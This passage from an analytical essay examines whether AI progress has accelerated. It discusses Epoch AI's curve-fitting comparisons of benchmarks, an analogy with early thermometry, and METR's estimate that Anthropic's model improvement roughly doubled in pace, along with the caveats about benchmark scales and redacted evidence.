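The best available way to address the worry about tests is to check other tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built only from mathematics problems, and one built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks.

The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For the index, for instance, they fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors, mainly over the following six months. Then they added the next result and repeated the process. They also interpolated daily values between releases, so that a cluster of releases would not look like faster progress, and got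 broadly the same answer.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI gives no precise figure for the new pace.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a system only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect acceleration with any confidence.

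A critic could take the same result as evidence that new tests caused the bend in the other measures. WeirdML, the one measure without a bend, is a single test with a shallow slope, used throughout, so it is the least exposed to a change of tests. The mathematics index is more exposed, because only one of its main benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and its slope is lower than those of the newer ones. Predicting later results doesn't settle this, because a bend caused by new tests would continue into the later data just as a real one would.

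Even so, progress probably did speed up in work that a program can check. Developers introduced a new kind of training in 2024, and systems became much better at mathematics and programming soon afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in those two fields, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well, and that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. It is much less certain that the pace roughly doubled, and the case that general ability accelerated equally is weak.

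Running the old systems on the new tests would help, as long as they don't all score near zero. Keeping one broad set of tests fixed for several years would also help. Epoch AI says the limiting factor in its analysis is the availability of benchmarks with a wide enough range.

The history of temperature gives some reason for optimism. Early thermometers had limited ranges too, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people wanted to measure. Mercury and alcohol also expand at slightly different rates, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer set to agree at two points disagree in between. Scientists had no true temperature to check them against, so they compared instruments, developed theories of heat, and used the theories to improve the instruments. They ended up with a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

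AI measurement could develop as thermometry did, but it has larger disagreements to resolve. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave modestly different readings, while the time horizon in minutes curves steeply upwards and the Epoch index is nearly straight. Thermometer makers also shared melting ice and boiling water as reference points, whereas the Epoch index uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose positions depend on the tests.

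### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline period starts almost exactly when Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up, so the new doubling would come on top of the earlier one. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95 by METR's central ratio of 1.9 gives a pace nearly four times that of 2023, though the two ratios come from different indexes and METR's covers only one company.

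According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but it does accept access and free use of models.

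The ratio of 1.9 comes from AECI, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as an internal version of the Epoch index. The ratio implies that in the year from October 2025, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate. METR's own judgement allows a wider range than its statistical interval, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

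The scores of released models alone are also consistent with Anthropic having made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Over a short period, a single leap is easy to confuse with a lasting speedup. On a trend of 15 points a year, a one-off jump of about nine points in the middle of a year would make a straight line fitted to that year's evenly spaced releases rise at 29 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single leap, and notes that recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Later models are the right evidence because the old slope should return after a single leap.

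The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public Epoch record rose by about 19 points a year after GPT-5, compared with a trend of 14, which also gives a ratio of about 1.4.

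The higher number may also partly reflect catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed that Anthropic's systems sped up about a year later than OpenAI's. If so, comparing Anthropic with its own past partly measures a change that other companies had already gone through. METR itself lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller.

The objection about units and tests applies fully to the AECI figure. AECI is the same kind of index, so its intervals depend on an assumed curve, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The choice of curve matters a lot near the ceiling. On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 98% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 73%. On the complementary log-log curve it is worth less than half as much as that lower step, and on the log-log curve it is worth somewhat more. The argument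 about rulers laid end to end doesn't resolve this problem, because the newest models are using a part of the ruler that earlier ones seldom reached. A change in Anthropic's mix of tests around October 2025 could also have changed the slope of the line.

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, and at the low end there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how well the evidence applies to messier work.

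METR did not rely on AECI alone, though. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Some of that evidence might avoid the objection. If a new training method matches an old one's result with a quarter of the computing power, the factor of four is a true ratio that doesn't depend on any scale of capability. If such savings arrived at a steadily increasing rate, that would be good evidence of faster research, whatever one thinks of the Epoch index. But outsiders can't check this evidence, and it does not seem to have been clear-cut even to insiders, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

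The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarizes this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. It would be much harder to argue that progress was "twice as fast" if the ratio were 1.4 instead of 1.9. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

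Cotra also uses the doubling to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so for overall progress to double, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' time and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only researchers' time gets a boost, that boost has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for uncertainty and arrives at four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Without the adjustment for harder ideas, the same arithmetic gives a boost of only about three if overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, and about 1.4 if it is 1.1 times as fast.
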